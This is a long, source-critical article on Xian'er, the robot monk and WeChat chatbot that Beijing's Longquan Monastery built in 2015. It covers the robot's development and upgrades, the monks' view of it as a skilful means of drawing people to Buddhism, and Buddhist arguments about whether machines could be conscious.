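# Xian'er, the Robot Monk of Longquan Monastery, and What Its Makers Said It Was

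## How Longquan Monastery made and upgraded the robot

Xian'er is a small talking robot in the shape of a Buddhist novice. Longquan Monastery, in the hills northwest of Beijing, unveiled it on 1 October 2015 and called it a *jiqi seng*, or "robot monk". It has a shaven head, a yellow robe and a touch screen on its chest, and it answers questions about Buddhism and daily life. People can also question a chatbot of the same name on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The name combines "virtuous" with an affectionate word for "silly". The robot's name and appearance come from a cartoon character that one of the monks drew some years earlier.

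The monks mostly described Xian'er as a way of drawing people to Buddhism. A few also talked about machine consciousness, and their remarks do not all agree. How seriously to take those remarks depends partly on what the robot could do, but the record of its abilities is less complete than its fame would suggest.

### The monastery and its abbot

Longquan ("Dragon Spring") dates from 957, but its current community was barely ten years old when it built the robot. According to Lewis (2018), *China's Robot Monk to Receive an AI Upgrade*, the temple fell into obscurity in the mid-twentieth century and reopened for services only in April 2005. RADII's *Robot Monks and AI Enlightenment*, a visitor's account from around 2018, puts the number of monks at 260.

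*Monastery's robot monk helping to spread the word* (Cheng, 2016) lists among them a mathematics Olympiad gold medallist, a professor from Beihang University, a philosophy graduate of Peking University and a monk with a doctorate in fluid mechanics from Tsinghua. Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, is about 30 kilometres from the monastery.

Xuecheng, born in 1966, was the abbot until 2018 and from 2015 also headed the Buddhist Association of China, the government-backed national body. In October 2006 he became the first monk in mainland China to start a blog, and in 2009 he began posting on Weibo, a service much like Twitter. *From Online Buddha Halls to Robot-Monks* (2020), by the scholar of religion Stefania Travagnin, gives the fullest account of the robot and of Xuecheng's thinking about media. Travagnin interviewed monks at Longquan in 2017 and 2019.

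Xuecheng argued that the Dharma (the Buddha's teaching) is ancient but its followers live now, so the sangha (the community of ordained monks and nuns) has to use the channels those followers use. He also argued in more Buddhist terms that every trade and organisation now depends on the Internet, and that being linked in this way is a form of collective karma, the joint effect of what many people do. He thought Buddhists who act one by one create only individual karma, which leaves them too weak to influence society much.

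Travagnin thinks the abbot treated media only as a way to deliver the message, and seemed unaware of or unconcerned by how a medium can change it. He did recognize that mobile phones could distract monks from their practice, and in his last two years as abbot he allowed only a small number of clerics in positions of responsibility to use them. Longquan used technology to reach the public, while most of its monks lived without it.

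### From cartoon to robot

The robot began as a cartoon character at the monastery's animation centre, which opened at the end of 2011 under the monk Xianfan, a graduate of China's central art academy. Xianfan drew Xian'er, and another monk, Xianshu, wrote the dialogue. The character is a naive novice who keeps getting things wrong in front of a learned master, and the stories mostly follow Xuecheng's teachings. In a preface to one of the comic books, Xuecheng praised the two monks for turning his words into pictures that anyone could follow. He thought comics worked well for this because people everywhere like them and they are easy to translate.

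The centre started with single-panel cartoons and moved on to strips, stop-motion films (some with figurines made of dough, a traditional Chinese craft), 3D animation and one-minute clips. By the time of Travagnin's article, it had produced more than a thousand cartoons about Xian'er. Monks and volunteers did the work. Tricycle, an American Buddhist magazine, reports that the filming took place in a mountain cave near the temple.

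Sources disagree about when Xianfan invented the character. Travagnin, Reuters' *Chinese robot monk blends science and Buddhism* and a CNN report quoted by Boing Boing (2016) all give 2013. Smithsonian Magazine, relaying the Guardian, says Xianfan sketched Xian'er in 2011, soon after he joined the temple, while Tatlow (2016), in the New York Times, connects the first design with a 2014 comic book series. The 2014 date is easy to explain, since the first book came out that year. The 2011 date could come from a real memory of an early sketch or from confusion with the founding of the animation centre. 2013 has the best support, and it also fits a stock reply from the chatbot's English version, which in August 2017 gave its age as four, the age of the cartoon rather than the robot.

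Planning for a robot began in early 2015. Travagnin names two outside experts who joined at the start: Yu Zhichen, chief executive of Turing Robot, and Song Yunfei, chief executive of One Robot. Tatlow, drawing on Chinese news reports, says the partners were about a dozen technology, culture and investment companies. She mentions the robotics firms Canbot and Turing Robotic Industries, and the company Interjoy. Reuters describes a joint project between one technology company and artificial intelligence experts from leading universities.

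In May 2018, CGTN's *Robot monk updated by Chinese tech firms* carried a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua that credits the temple's own technology team with developing the robot "independently". This is hard to reconcile with the partners named in the earlier accounts, which are more believable. Nobody has published a breakdown of who did what. Tatlow called several of the companies in April 2016 and got no answers, so it is unclear whether the monks wrote any of the software or mainly supplied the character, the voice and the words.

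The monks activated the robot on 25 September 2015, which they treat as its birthday, and showed it to the public on 1 October at the temple's National Day gala. Its WeChat account opened to users the same day. Within a few days it was at an animation festival in Guangzhou, where a poster invited people to form a karmic connection with the first Buddhist robot monk in Chinese history.

Dated photographs from the gala and from Guangzhou, reproduced in Chen's (2016) *New-age robot offers centuries-old wisdom in Beijing temple*, show that Xian'er debuted in October 2015. The robot became famous in 2016, and some coverage makes it seem a year newer than it is. Most of the English-language reports date from April 2016, and South China Morning Post's *Robo-monk* introduces Xian'er as the temple's "new house guest". Guo's *China's monk robot Xian'er to 'speak' English* dates its online popularity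 to 2016.

### What the first robot did

The first robot stood about 60 centimetres tall and rolled on wheels. Reuters gives the most exact list of its functions: about 20 simple questions listed on its chest screen, seven types of motion, and movement on spoken command. It could also chant mantras and play Buddhist music. Cheng adds that it could control home appliances, which the monks had no use for. This function suggests that at least part of the machine came from a general household product. Touch sensors made the robot complain when someone handled its ears or its bottom, and it also drove away when someone handled its bottom.

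CNN's *Temple's Chatty Robot Monk Dispenses Buddhist Wisdom in China* gives a higher number of questions, "up to 100". One figure may count the questions listed on the screen and the other everything the robot could respond to, but neither outlet explains its number.

Nearly everyone who "talked to Xian'er" used the WeChat account, not the robot itself. There was only one robot, and Reuters found that it spent most of its days on a shelf in an office and rarely appeared in the temple. When Tatlow's party came to see it, staff said it was recharging for a visit by government officials.

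The robot's replies reportedly came largely from Xuecheng. Xiandu, the monk in charge of artificial intelligence and information technology, said in 2018 that they were based mainly on the abbot's thought, and Lewis describes a database built on questions that Xuecheng had answered over many years. Xuecheng had replied to thousands of questions on Weibo, so those replies are the likeliest source, though neither Xiandu nor Lewis names the platform. According to the Xinhua dispatch, the temple was also planning a database of the robot's own questions and answers. This may be a second collection, or the first may have been less orderly than Lewis's description implies.

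Visitors could ask the robot about the meaning of life by tapping a question on its screen or speaking to it, and people at home could type the question into WeChat. In April 2016, the WeChat reply was a line credited to "my master" about helping more people to leave bitterness behind and gain happiness. By July 2018, TechNode (2018) was reporting a quite different reply, a passage on material, spiritual and religious life from Feng Zikai, a lay Buddhist writer who had used drawings to spread Buddhist teaching decades earlier. So the program either had several answers to the question or had acquired a new one.

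No source explains how the software matched questions to replies, how many replies it held, or whether the robot and the WeChat account ran on the same program. It is also unclear who wrote the jokes. Xianshu is a likely candidate because he worked on the cartoon, but no source credits him with them.

There are some hints that Xian'er's replies were written in advance. Guo calls the simple English answers "pre-programed". Tatlow in 2016 and Travagnin in December 2018 both asked about Xian'er's parents and were told that robots do not have any. The replies about food were inconsistent. In 2016 the robot told a reporter that robots never eat, but in 2018 the WeChat account said it liked ice cream. A stock of separately written lines would produce roughly this mix of repetition and contradiction. This is weak evidence from a handful of translated exchanges, but nothing in the published conversations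 requires a program that composed its own views.

When the software had no answer, it often promised to ask its master. Shine, a Shanghai news site, reports that it gave this response to "Who am I?", and Tatlow got the same response when she asked whether there could be another Cultural Revolution. The promise made an ordinary failure to find a match sound like a novice deferring to his teacher. Han Yu, who led the robot team, said in 2017 that when the robot does not know how to reply, it says so. There is no sign that anyone ever took such a question to Xuecheng. It is also impossible to tell whether the Cultural Revolution question found no match or triggered a block that someone had written for political topics.

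### Later versions

In April 2016 Xianfan promised a "more intelligent" second generation, which the monastery introduced that October. The new robot was taller, with moving arms and more ways of communicating, and it did not replace the first. Guo's figure of 110 centimetres for the robot in 2017, instead of the usual 60, probably refers to this second model.

The next upgrade let the chatbot answer questions in written English. Han's team of monks and volunteers had the idea in May 2017, according to China Daily's *Robot monk learns to 'speak' English* (2017), and the WeChat account announced the feature on 16 August. By half past five the next afternoon, it had received 42,000 questions in English. The robot itself still spoke only Mandarin, and the team was looking for a boy with fluent English to record a voice for it. In the announcement, which China Daily's *Beijing's robot monk can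 now speak English* (2017) summarises, Xian'er pleads that it is "just a little monk" and asks for easy questions. When the English version could not answer a question, it most often replied "Amitabha!", the name of a Buddha, which Chinese Buddhists use as a greeting and an all-purpose exclamation.

In May 2018, at a robotics summit in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, Xiandu announced an agreement with two large Chinese technology companies, iFlytek and Tencent, that aimed to produce a third generation of the robot. iFlytek was to improve how the robot handled language, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, was to improve its data processing.

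That third robot appeared in June 2018, a month later, with the same body shape as the first. Given the short gap, it probably contained little of the two companies' work, unless they had started well before they signed. No account describes what they delivered. TechNode reported in July that the monastery's information centre was still working on AI to improve Xian'er, in the hope that it would one day read and parse scripture.

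Travagnin met the new version in early June 2019. Her group asked it to dance and to walk in a circle, but it did neither. It asked why it had to and rejected every reason they gave. She treats these questions and objections as a sign of greater sophistication, and she rates the robot more responsive than Apple's Siri. She may be right, but a short script could produce the same scene, since a program can reject every reason without understanding any of them. The first robot had also rebuffed people, telling CNN's team to leave it alone. The encounter shows that the makers had designed a more argumentative character, but one visit cannot establish whether they had also built a more capable program.

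The figures for Xian'er's audience come from the temple and its account:

| Date | Reported WeChat following |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | more than 5,000 |
| August 2017 | about 1.2 million, growing by over 1,000 a day |
| May 2018 | more than 1.37 million |

The monastery also claimed daily exchanges with about 100,000 people, which Xuecheng celebrated on Weibo as an achievement for the whole community. No outsider has checked these figures. If they are right, about one follower in fourteen would have used the chatbot each day, which is a lot for an account of this kind. The follower totals also imply that growth had slowed to more than 600 a day between August 2017 and May 2018. Even if the true figures were much lower, the chatbot reached far more people than the robot on its shelf could have. The development team found that most questions were about love, stress, annoyance and confusion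 in life.

### Xuecheng's fall and the robot after 2018

In the summer of 2018, fellow monks accused Xuecheng of harassing nuns and demanding sexual favours from them. South China Morning Post's *Chinese monk accused of sexual harassment resigns as chairman of Buddhist Association* reports that the accusations also included illegal building work and embezzlement. He resigned from the Buddhist Association on 15 August, after the government's religious affairs administration opened an investigation. Eight days later, the administration announced that police were investigating claims of sexual assault, according to Associated Press' *Police probe sexual misconduct claims against Chinese monk* (2018). Xuecheng denied the claims. He also lost his post as abbot of Longquan.

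Xian'er continued after Xuecheng's resignation, at least at first, even though its answers and stories had relied heavily on him. Travagnin found the monastery still selling Xian'er souvenirs in June 2019, and the WeChat account was still posting recordings of Xian'er reciting scripture at the end of that month. The cartoons continued to echo Xuecheng's words, and comic books published after his resignation even included prefaces by him. It is unknown whether anyone removed his answers from the chatbot.

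The only visible move away from Xian'er came at a vegetarian restaurant that a lay volunteer had opened near the monastery in 2016 under the name Xian'er Family. Between late 2018 and March 2019, the restaurant changed its name and replaced Xian'er's image with a red bird. Some customers complained online that they missed him. Their comments didn't mention Xuecheng or Longquan, which Travagnin takes as a sign that the character had gained a following of its own.

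New rules on online religion were a second possible threat. Regulations in force from February 2018 called for oversight of religious activity on the Internet, and a related document prohibited online practices with no offline counterpart. In September 2018 the authorities also acted against online incense burning and liturgies. A chatbot that gives Buddhist counsel and times its users' meditation sessions could plausibly violate such rules, but Travagnin had seen no effect on online Buddhist practice by June 2019.

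There are more recent records of Longquan's other work in artificial intelligence. In *The Chinese Buddhist Canon from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, the Longquan monk Xianchao (2019) describes software that recognises the characters and layout of old printed pages and can find typing errors in modern editions. He was still presenting work on text recognition for old Chinese books in 2024.

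Web and news searches found no version of Xian'er built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They also found no dated report of the robot's condition in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether it still answers visitors at Longquan.

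## The monks' main account: a way to draw people to Buddhism

The monks at Longquan explained Xian'er with a standard Buddhist concept. When Travagnin interviewed them in September and October 2017, and again in June 2019, they told her that technology is just an expedient, or *fangbian*. *Fangbian* is the Chinese word for the Sanskrit *upāya*, which English writers usually translate as "skilful means".

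### Skilful means

A skilful means is a method that suits a particular audience and has value only because it leads them towards the Dharma. The best-known example comes from the Lotus Sutra, one of the most widely read scriptures in Chinese Buddhism. A father sees his children playing in a burning house. They ignore his warnings, so he promises them the carts they have always wanted, and they run outside. The promise works because it suits those children, and its value lies in getting them out of the house.

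The monks applied this to Xian'er by reasoning that people would hear of the robot, get curious and visit the monastery, where they would encounter the teaching and the human monks. They also told Travagnin that Xian'er mirrors any monk at Longquan, so someone who takes an interest in the robot should take an interest in the resident sangha too. For this purpose, the robot doesn't need to be wise, let alone conscious. It hardly needs to be present, and the first one spent much of its time on an office shelf.

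Xianxun, another Longquan monk, made a similar point to CNN without the technical term. He said that Xian'er was not a mascot, but that novelty naturally attracts people. Someone who starts out as "a white sheet of paper," he said, needs time to connect with Buddhism and has to get interested first.

At least one of the chatbot's replies fits this account closely. When Travagnin asked it on WeChat how to reach Buddhahood, it answered that the first step is to find a pure and harmonious sangha, just as a child who wants to learn must first find a school. Whoever chose that reply was using the chatbot to point people towards a monastic community.

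Xuecheng came closest to defining skilful means in *听学诚法师谈龙泉寺海外弘法*, Xing's August 2017 interview with him for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. He said that spreading Buddhism depends on the opportunities of the age and the capacities of the people who hear it, so Buddhists have to adapt to different periods, places and groups. He was talking about Longquan's work abroad rather than the robot, but this general policy would cover the robot too.

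It is hard to tell how well the robot drew people to Buddhism. The Longquan community told Travagnin that visits had increased, and CNN reported that some people came from as far away as Shanghai to see it. According to a report compiled at the monastery, an average of thirteen articles a day about Xian'er appeared on social media between April 2016 and January 2017, and 770,000 users responded to them. These figures measure attention, but the monks' argument depends most on visitors going on to study Buddhism. Nobody has published an estimate of how many did, or any visitor counts. There is even some reason for doubt, since people who like the character without knowing where he comes from have no particular reason to visit.

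### Xianfan on science, money and the single robot

Most of the statements of purpose in the 2016 coverage come from Xianfan, who drew the character. He told Reuters that science and Buddhism are "not opposing nor contradicting" and that people can combine them. The Guardian's *Robot monk to spread Buddhist wisdom to the digital generation* quotes him calling Xian'er "a reflection of innovative Buddhist spirit" that might help traditional Buddhism reach a wider public. He told CNN that the robot had no promotional or commercial purpose, and that the monks only wanted to explore how to fuse Buddhism with science and to show that the two don't conflict.

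Xianfan probably used "not promotional" to mean that the monastery was not advertising itself or a product. Taken literally, the phrase contradicts the other monks, who said that the robot was there to attract people. It is also hard to reconcile with his own explanation, which *Robo-monk Offers Ancient Wisdom at Beijing Temple* (Lewis, 2016) takes from People's Daily: "We made Xian'er to preach Buddhist doctrines in a modern way."

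The message about science has a slightly different purpose, though, because a robot monk could show that Buddhists are at ease with technology even if nobody learned any Buddhism from it. Xuecheng cared about this reputation too. In Shine's *Words of wisdom from iconic monk*, he says he wants to break the stereotype of Buddhism as pessimistic and superstitious. Han, Zhuang and Tang, in *I HAVE A QUESTION*, report his complaint that many people still think of Buddhism as burning incense and kneeling. People who believe this are unlikely to visit a monastery for its teaching, so changing their minds could reasonably count as a skilful means as well.

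Xianfan's claim that the project was not commercial needs qualifying. In *A Robot Monk Captivates China, Mixing Spirituality With Artificial Intelligence* (Tatlow, The New York Times, 2016), Xianfan describes the robot's development as being for "the public welfare". In July 2018 TechNode reported that the temple did not plan to profit from Xian'er or related products. But Travagnin found that Longquan had been selling Xian'er souvenirs, from T-shirts to magnets, since July 2016, at the monastery, elsewhere in Beijing and at its branch temples abroad. The sales continued after the Buddhist Association of China ruled against the commercialisation of Buddhism in August 2018, and Travagnin infers from this that nobody had treated them as a violation.

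A temple can sell souvenirs without making a profit, and no source says where the money went. The claim that the project was not commercial is most convincing as an explanation of why the robot itself was not for sale. According to Lewis, several people wanted a robot monk of their own, and Xianfan insisted that there was only one Xian'er because this was "not a commercial endeavor".

Xianfan's "only one" remark was true when he made it, and he told Beijing News that it was true "for now". The monastery added a second robot that October and a third in 2018. Lewis repeated the remark in May 2018, but the quotation was two years old, so it doesn't show what Xianfan thought by then.

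### The robot as a beginner

The monks also described Xian'er, meaning the character more than the machine, as a picture of someone at the start of Buddhist practice. When people asked Xuecheng to introduce Xian'er, he often answered, "We are all Xian'er," by which he meant monks and laypeople alike. He said everyone has a Xian'er in their heart, which Travagnin explains as the young practitioner inside each person, who has attachments and faults but is determined to learn. The character speaks with a child's voice and never grows older.

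The robot's name reflects the same idea. The first character, *xian*, also begins the names of Xianfan and Xianshu, so "Xian'er" looks like the name of a Longquan monk. The second, *er*, means "silly" in an affectionate sense, and The New York Times translates the robot's full title as "Worthy Stupid Robot Monk".

*Er* is also the Chinese word for "two", which allows a more doctrinal reading of the name. Many Buddhists distinguish relative truth, the everyday world of separate people and things, from absolute truth, the way things ultimately are. An advanced practitioner is supposed to experience the two as one reality. This is called non-duality, or *bu'er* in Chinese, literally "not two". On this reading, Xian'er is "Xian Two" rather than "Xian One" because he still sees two. His home is the Temple of Non-Duality. It is unclear whether Xianfan intended this meaning when he named the character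 or someone noticed it afterwards.

People at Longquan often use a third label for Xian'er, *lüshi*, which Travagnin translates as "lawyer". That is the word's everyday meaning, but in Buddhist use it means a master of the Vinaya, the code of monastic discipline. She explains that the title stresses the importance of discipline, which monks learn first, so it marks Xian'er as a beginner. That explanation fits the Buddhist meaning less well, since a Vinaya master is an expert. The monks may have found it funny to give a bumbling novice such a grand title.

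Xian'er's image as a beginner supports the monks' account that the robot was meant to draw people to Buddhism, because a novice who gets things wrong is easier to approach than a learned master. The robot's scripted lines didn't always fit that image. When RADII's writer visited, it objected to anyone who didn't call it "master".

Xuecheng's statement "We are all Xian'er" compares people with a cartoon boy who is trying to become a better Buddhist, although it could sound like a claim about people and machines. He would have had reason to say it even if no one had built a robot.

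### What the robot and the comics say about robots

Xian'er's replies generally present it as a machine. The WeChat account said that robots have no parents, and when Tatlow asked it who Xi Jinping was, it answered, "A robot doesn't know any people." When CNN's team asked the robot itself who its parents were, it replied, "Do the designers count?" Asked where it came from, it said that human beings could not answer that question either.

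The comics make similar jokes. In September and October 2015 the animation centre posted strips on WeChat in which the cartoon novice meets the robot. In one, the novice wants it to clean the toilet. Another has as its title a line about an action missing from the robot's program. The novice also resents the robot's fame. Travagnin finds the robot in these strips less human than the boy, since it has an off switch and shows fewer emotions, but she thinks it seems to have reached a higher level of Buddhist cultivation. That is odd for a character who is supposed to be a beginner, though it may just be a comic reversal in which the novice's copy behaves better than he does.

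None of these lines, whether a denial or a claim to love ice cream, is evidence of what it is like to be Xian'er, if it is like anything. If someone writes "Robots do not have parents" into a database, the program will produce it in response to the right question, just as it would have produced "I miss my mother" if the writer had typed that instead.

Many of Xian'er's replies came from Xuecheng's old answers to the public, but someone must have written the ones about robots specially. Over three years, the writers reminded people in several wordings that Xian'er was a robot, when they could easily have given it a tragic childhood or a previous life. This suggests that they did not want to pass it off as a person, but it is weak evidence of what they believed. They were writing jokes, and "A robot doesn't know any people" was also a safe way to avoid discussing China's president.

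People's behavior around the robot is better evidence. As of Travagnin's 2020 article, nobody bowed or prostrated themselves before Xian'er, and it performed no ceremonies. At Kodai-ji, a temple in Kyoto, priests have prayed and prostrated themselves before Mindar, an android that represents the bodhisattva of compassion, just as they would before a statue. Since 2017, Japanese Buddhists have also used Pepper, a mass-produced robot, to officiate at funerals. Longquan had the robe, the chants and the publicity to try something similar, but it used Xian'er only for conversation and entertainment.

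### Fixed answers and distracted monks

The concept of skilful means also provides a standard for criticising the robot. Yinneng, a monk in Shenzhen who mixes sutra recitation with modern music, told Travagnin that Buddhism can adapt to the time without compromising the Buddha's core principles. Travagnin's criticism of Xuecheng applies to the requirement not to compromise those principles. If Xuecheng was not concerned with how a medium can change a message, he had no obvious way to check that the message was still intact.

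The chatbot's replies show how this could go wrong. In 2016 it answered "I want to die" with "Don't assume you're the most pathetic person in the world." A teacher might help a particular student by saying this, but the chatbot could not know who had typed the words or why, and the reply is alarming as a response to everyone who types them. Xian'er suited young people with phones as a group, but it could not judge what each of them needed, as the father in the Lotus Sutra could with his own children. None of the monks' published remarks addresses this problem.

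Clerics at other monasteries did talk to Travagnin about distraction and isolation. Some said social media could harm individual practice, especially for young monks, who in their view need a master's direct supervision. Others accepted that machines can alienate people, but still saw a need for machines that help people look inward, as long as those people find a way to reconnect with others. Nuns said that building a community online could easily cut people off from the one around them, in religion as in the rest of social life. Laypeople agreed that technology was convenient (*fangbian* is also the everyday Chinese word for this), but said that practising online did not feel the same.

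Longquan's own answer was to keep much of its religious practice away from devices. Xuecheng restricted the monks' use of phones, and technology workers who came on retreat had to hand theirs in. He told Shine that time away from phones and the Internet let these guests sort out their confusions. This is consistent with treating technology as a skilful means, since the robot draws people to the monastery, where they can practise without devices. But keeping devices out of religious practice does not help people who only ever use the chatbot.

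### Tool or spiritual friend

Some of those people seem to have used Xian'er for more than an introduction to Buddhism. On WeChat they could meditate with it for a set time to the sound of a wooden fish (a hollow percussion block used in chanting), and it would announce when the time was up. They could also shower it with lotus petals to make it happy.

In *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, an essay published by Georgetown University, Travagnin (2026) writes that Longquan developed Xian'er as an *upāya*, to attract visitors and adapt Buddhism to the modern world. But several young practitioners talked and practised with it, and in her view this made it "in certain respects" a *kalyāṇamitra*, a "virtuous friend" who guides a practitioner towards enlightenment.

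The essay gives two arguments that an AI could fill this role. The roboticist Masahiro Mori holds that everything, including machines, has Buddha-nature, the capacity to become a Buddha. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that robots could replace humans in spiritual matters if people imagine them as free of human failings. Travagnin also asks why anyone would prefer such a friend to the bodhisattvas, the beings Buddhists have traditionally turned to for help, and leaves the question open.

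Her evidence for calling Xian'er a friend is slight. She doesn't say how many practitioners she has in mind or what they gained, and she is also the main source for the monks' view, so her claim is not independent confirmation. Mori's argument is too broad to support the claim, because it would apply equally to the wooden fish. Someone could feel guided by Xian'er, but a friend on the path would at least need to notice whether that person was making progress, which a program with stock replies could not do.

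Still, people may not have used the robot as the monks intended, and the roles of teacher and means of reaching the Dharma can overlap, since a good teacher is both. NUS's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* (2026) summarises an article by the historian Jack Meng-Tat Chia, who notes that Buddhists already use AI for practical jobs such as translating scriptures and digitising fragile manuscripts.

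No Longquan monk seems to have answered the Georgetown essay. Some monks described Xian'er as more than a way to attract people. Xianxin told Shine that the monks built it because research on artificial intelligence could help people discover their own minds, and Xianqing told RADII that the next step after artificial intelligence was an "artificial heart".

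## Whether the monks thought a robot could be a sentient being

No monk at Longquan is on record as saying that Xian'er was conscious. The monks who discussed the matter with Travagnin said that robots have no consciousness. Two others, Xianxin and Xianqing, made remarks that sound more ambitious but probably weren't claims about the robot. Xianxin's remark is hard to interpret, though, because only an English version has turned up.

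### What the terms mean

"Sentient being" translates the Sanskrit *sattva* and the Chinese *youqing*, literally "having feeling". Han Xiao (2020), in *機器之心* ("The Heart of the Machine"), explains that the term covers living things that have feelings and consciousness but have not freed themselves from ignorance, and so are reborn. They live in six realms, as gods, asuras (jealous, quarrelsome demigods), humans, animals, hungry ghosts or inhabitants of hell. Grass, trees and stones are insentient. The Buddhist term therefore has more conditions than the English word. A machine that felt pain, but had no past or future lives and whose actions had no moral consequences, would be hard to classify.

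Most East Asian Buddhists think that all sentient beings have Buddha-nature, the capacity to become a Buddha, but they disagree about whether anything else has it. The Daily Enlightenment's *Top Ten Buddhist FAQs On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that if all sentient beings have Buddha-nature, insentient things do not, and that a robot which merely resembles a sentient being is still insentient. The first step doesn't follow, just as the fact that all dogs have legs doesn't show that cats have none. The claim that insentient things lack Buddha-nature needs its own support from scripture, and many Chinese Buddhists rejected it.

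Whether Xian'er was conscious is a separate question from whether a later robot could be, whether robots have Buddha-nature, and whether a monastery could ordain one. A Buddhist may believe that a stone has Buddha-nature but feels nothing. Monks cannot ordain a dog, even though it is sentient, because the monastic code requires candidates to be human.

### "Robots do not have consciousness (yet)"

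Monks at Longquan told Travagnin that robots, including robot monks, could not replace humans or become better than them. She gives their reason as "robots do not have consciousness (yet)". The "yet" limits the claim to the machines that existed so far. Without it, the monks could have meant that no machine could ever be conscious.

The sentence is Travagnin's paraphrase, and she doesn't give the Chinese. She often puts her own qualifications in brackets, as in "(some varieties of) Buddhism and (some) Buddhists", so the "(yet)" may well be hers. It could also be her way of combining several answers, if some monks said "not yet" and others said "no". Either way, the monks thought the robots of their day, including their own, were not conscious.

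Travagnin contrasts this with the roboticist Mori's view that machines have Buddha-nature. She suggests that the difference may come from history, since Japan has old legends about automata and China may not. But China has at least one such legend, in the Daoist classic *Liezi*, about a craftsman who presents a king with an artificial man that sings and dances. The two views also may not conflict, because Mori was talking about Buddha-nature and the monks were talking about consciousness.

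### Xianxin and the eight consciousnesses

Xianxin's remark comes closest to granting a robot a mind. He told Shine that "the consciousness of a robot is one of the consciousnesses", and said this means that humans have a very limited understanding of how it works. He added that research on artificial intelligence could help people "reach the seventh and eighth consciousness level in Buddhism".

The numbers come from Yogācāra, an Indian Buddhist school whose teachings the monk Xuanzang translated into Chinese in the seventh century. It divides the mind into eight consciousnesses:

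| Consciousness | What it does |
|---|---|
| First to fifth | See, hear, smell, taste and touch |
| Sixth | Thinks, and judges what the senses take in |
| Seventh (*manas*) | Constantly mistakes the eighth for a permanent self |
| Eighth (*ālaya*, the "store") | Keeps "seeds", including traces of past deeds, that later ripen into experience |

The Taiwanese monk Hsing Yun, in *總論八識* ("A General Account of the Eight Consciousnesses"), gives the example of a flower. The senses take in its colour, scent and shape, but the sixth consciousness is needed to judge it beautiful or ugly. Zhu Min (2020) explains in *人工智能的“心識”限度* ("The Limits of Mind in Artificial Intelligence") that the seventh and eighth consciousnesses are harder to illustrate because they lie beyond ordinary experience.

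According to Yogācāra, every ordinary person already has all eight consciousnesses, so nobody needs to "reach" the last two. Xianxin presumably meant that people could become aware of them. The word "level" may have come from a reporter or translator.

Taken literally, his comment about robots means that a robot has some kind of consciousness, perhaps the sixth, since a program can sort and classify. He may have meant only that artificial intelligence imitates one of the eight consciousnesses and leaves people to explore the others in themselves. The comment can also be read in light of the Yogācāra teaching that nothing exists apart from consciousness. On that reading, the robot is an appearance in the minds of the people who see it, and any consciousness involved is theirs.

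The second reading fits best with the rest of what he said, which is about people discovering their own minds. The odd English could be due to translation. The Chinese word *yishi* means consciousness in general, but it is also the technical name of the sixth of the eight consciousnesses. If Xianxin said that *yishi* is only one of the eight, it would follow that people who study only *yishi* understand little of the mind, and the "which means" in the English version would make sense.

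This is a guess. Two Chinese-language searches did not find the original remark, and Shine's article is undated. Xianxin also spoke about artificial intelligence at a Buddhist seminar in Beijing, but Longquan Monastery's notice, *龙泉寺法师应邀参加2017年佛教思想建设研讨会* (2018), gives only the title of his talk, "Practice and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Longquan Monastery". As it stands, his remark is weak evidence that anyone at Longquan believed in robot consciousness.

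### Xianqing's "artificial heart"

Xianqing, who has a doctorate in engineering thermophysics from Tsinghua University, was describing machines that did not exist when he told RADII that artificial intelligence is "the easy part" and that the "second and more necessary step is artificial heart, artificial enlightenment". He said that once society turns its attention to the heart, "we will begin to program hearts", and that altruism will then guide the intelligence, so people will be able to trust robots and won't need to fear them.

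Nearly all of this is in the future tense, which implies that Xian'er doesn't have a heart now. Xianqing also says in the article that technology has taken only "the first tiny steps" of a long journey. RADII attributes the goal of artificial enlightenment to the monks in general, but Xianqing is the only monk it quotes.

It is less clear whether Xianqing's future robots would be conscious. Programmers could make a machine act generously without making it feel anything, and this might be enough for the trust he wanted. But he spoke of "enlightenment", which in Buddhism normally happens to a sentient being. He may have meant the word literally, but he more likely used it as a grander name for good behaviour, because his explanation is all about safety.

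Xianfan and Xuecheng, the two people whose views would matter most, seem not to have addressed whether the robot was sentient. None of the coverage of the robot quotes either of them on the question, and searches in Chinese found no such statement by Xianfan. It is harder to be sure about Xuecheng, because his many online replies could easily include a remark about it that no journalist reported.

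### Feeling, karma and rebirth

The monks don't explain in their published remarks why robots lack consciousness, but other Buddhist writers have offered arguments. Han Xiao uses the texts of Theravāda, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. These texts divide a person into five aggregates: body, feeling, perception, volition and consciousness.

Han follows a single act of seeing through its stages. Seeing requires a working eye, a visible object, light and attention. The mind sees the object, receives it, investigates it and determines what it is. Up to seven more moments follow, in which the person likes or dislikes the object, forms an intention and makes karma. Han argues that AI feels no pleasure or pain in these moments, so it has no intentions of the relevant kind and makes no karma. It also lacks a stream of consciousness that could come from a past life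 or continue into another.

Most of the argument depends on the premise that AI feels nothing, which Han mostly asserts rather than defends. The premise is safe enough for Xian'er, whose complaints are stock phrases, but it would need support for a more advanced machine. Han also says that AI lacks the complete aggregates as a "material basis" and classes the first four aggregates as material. Buddhist texts normally class only the body as material and treat the other four as mental. With that corrected, Han's claim about the aggregates amounts to saying that AI has no mind, which is what Han set out to prove.

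The argument about rebirth also has a gap, because Han doesn't consider whether a being could be reborn in a machine as it could in a human embryo. An embryo has a past life only because a being that died elsewhere is reborn in it. That people built the machine doesn't rule out the same thing happening there, though a Buddhist could doubt that it ever does.

Han considers the objection that an AI might seem nearer to Buddhahood than people are, because Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self and an AI has no self and no cravings. Han replies that people become free by working on their attachments and suffering, and an AI has none to work on. This is a problem for Xianqing's plan to program selflessness, at least if he meant enlightenment literally, because the machine would have no selfishness to overcome. Han still allows that a future machine would in some sense have the potential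 for Buddhahood if it became aware of itself, perceived the suffering of others and sacrificed itself for them.

Zhu Min is more pessimistic and concludes that, from a Yogācāra standpoint, artificial life with a human mind is impossible. Zhu's main argument is that all mental activity grows out of the eighth consciousness, or store consciousness, which engineers have no way to build because cognitive science has no corresponding concept. This shows that nobody knows how to make a store consciousness on purpose, but it doesn't rule out one arising in a machine, since nobody designed the human one either. Still, if all mental activity does grow out of the eighth consciousness, a robot could not have the sixth by itself, which counts against the literal reading of Xianxin's remark.

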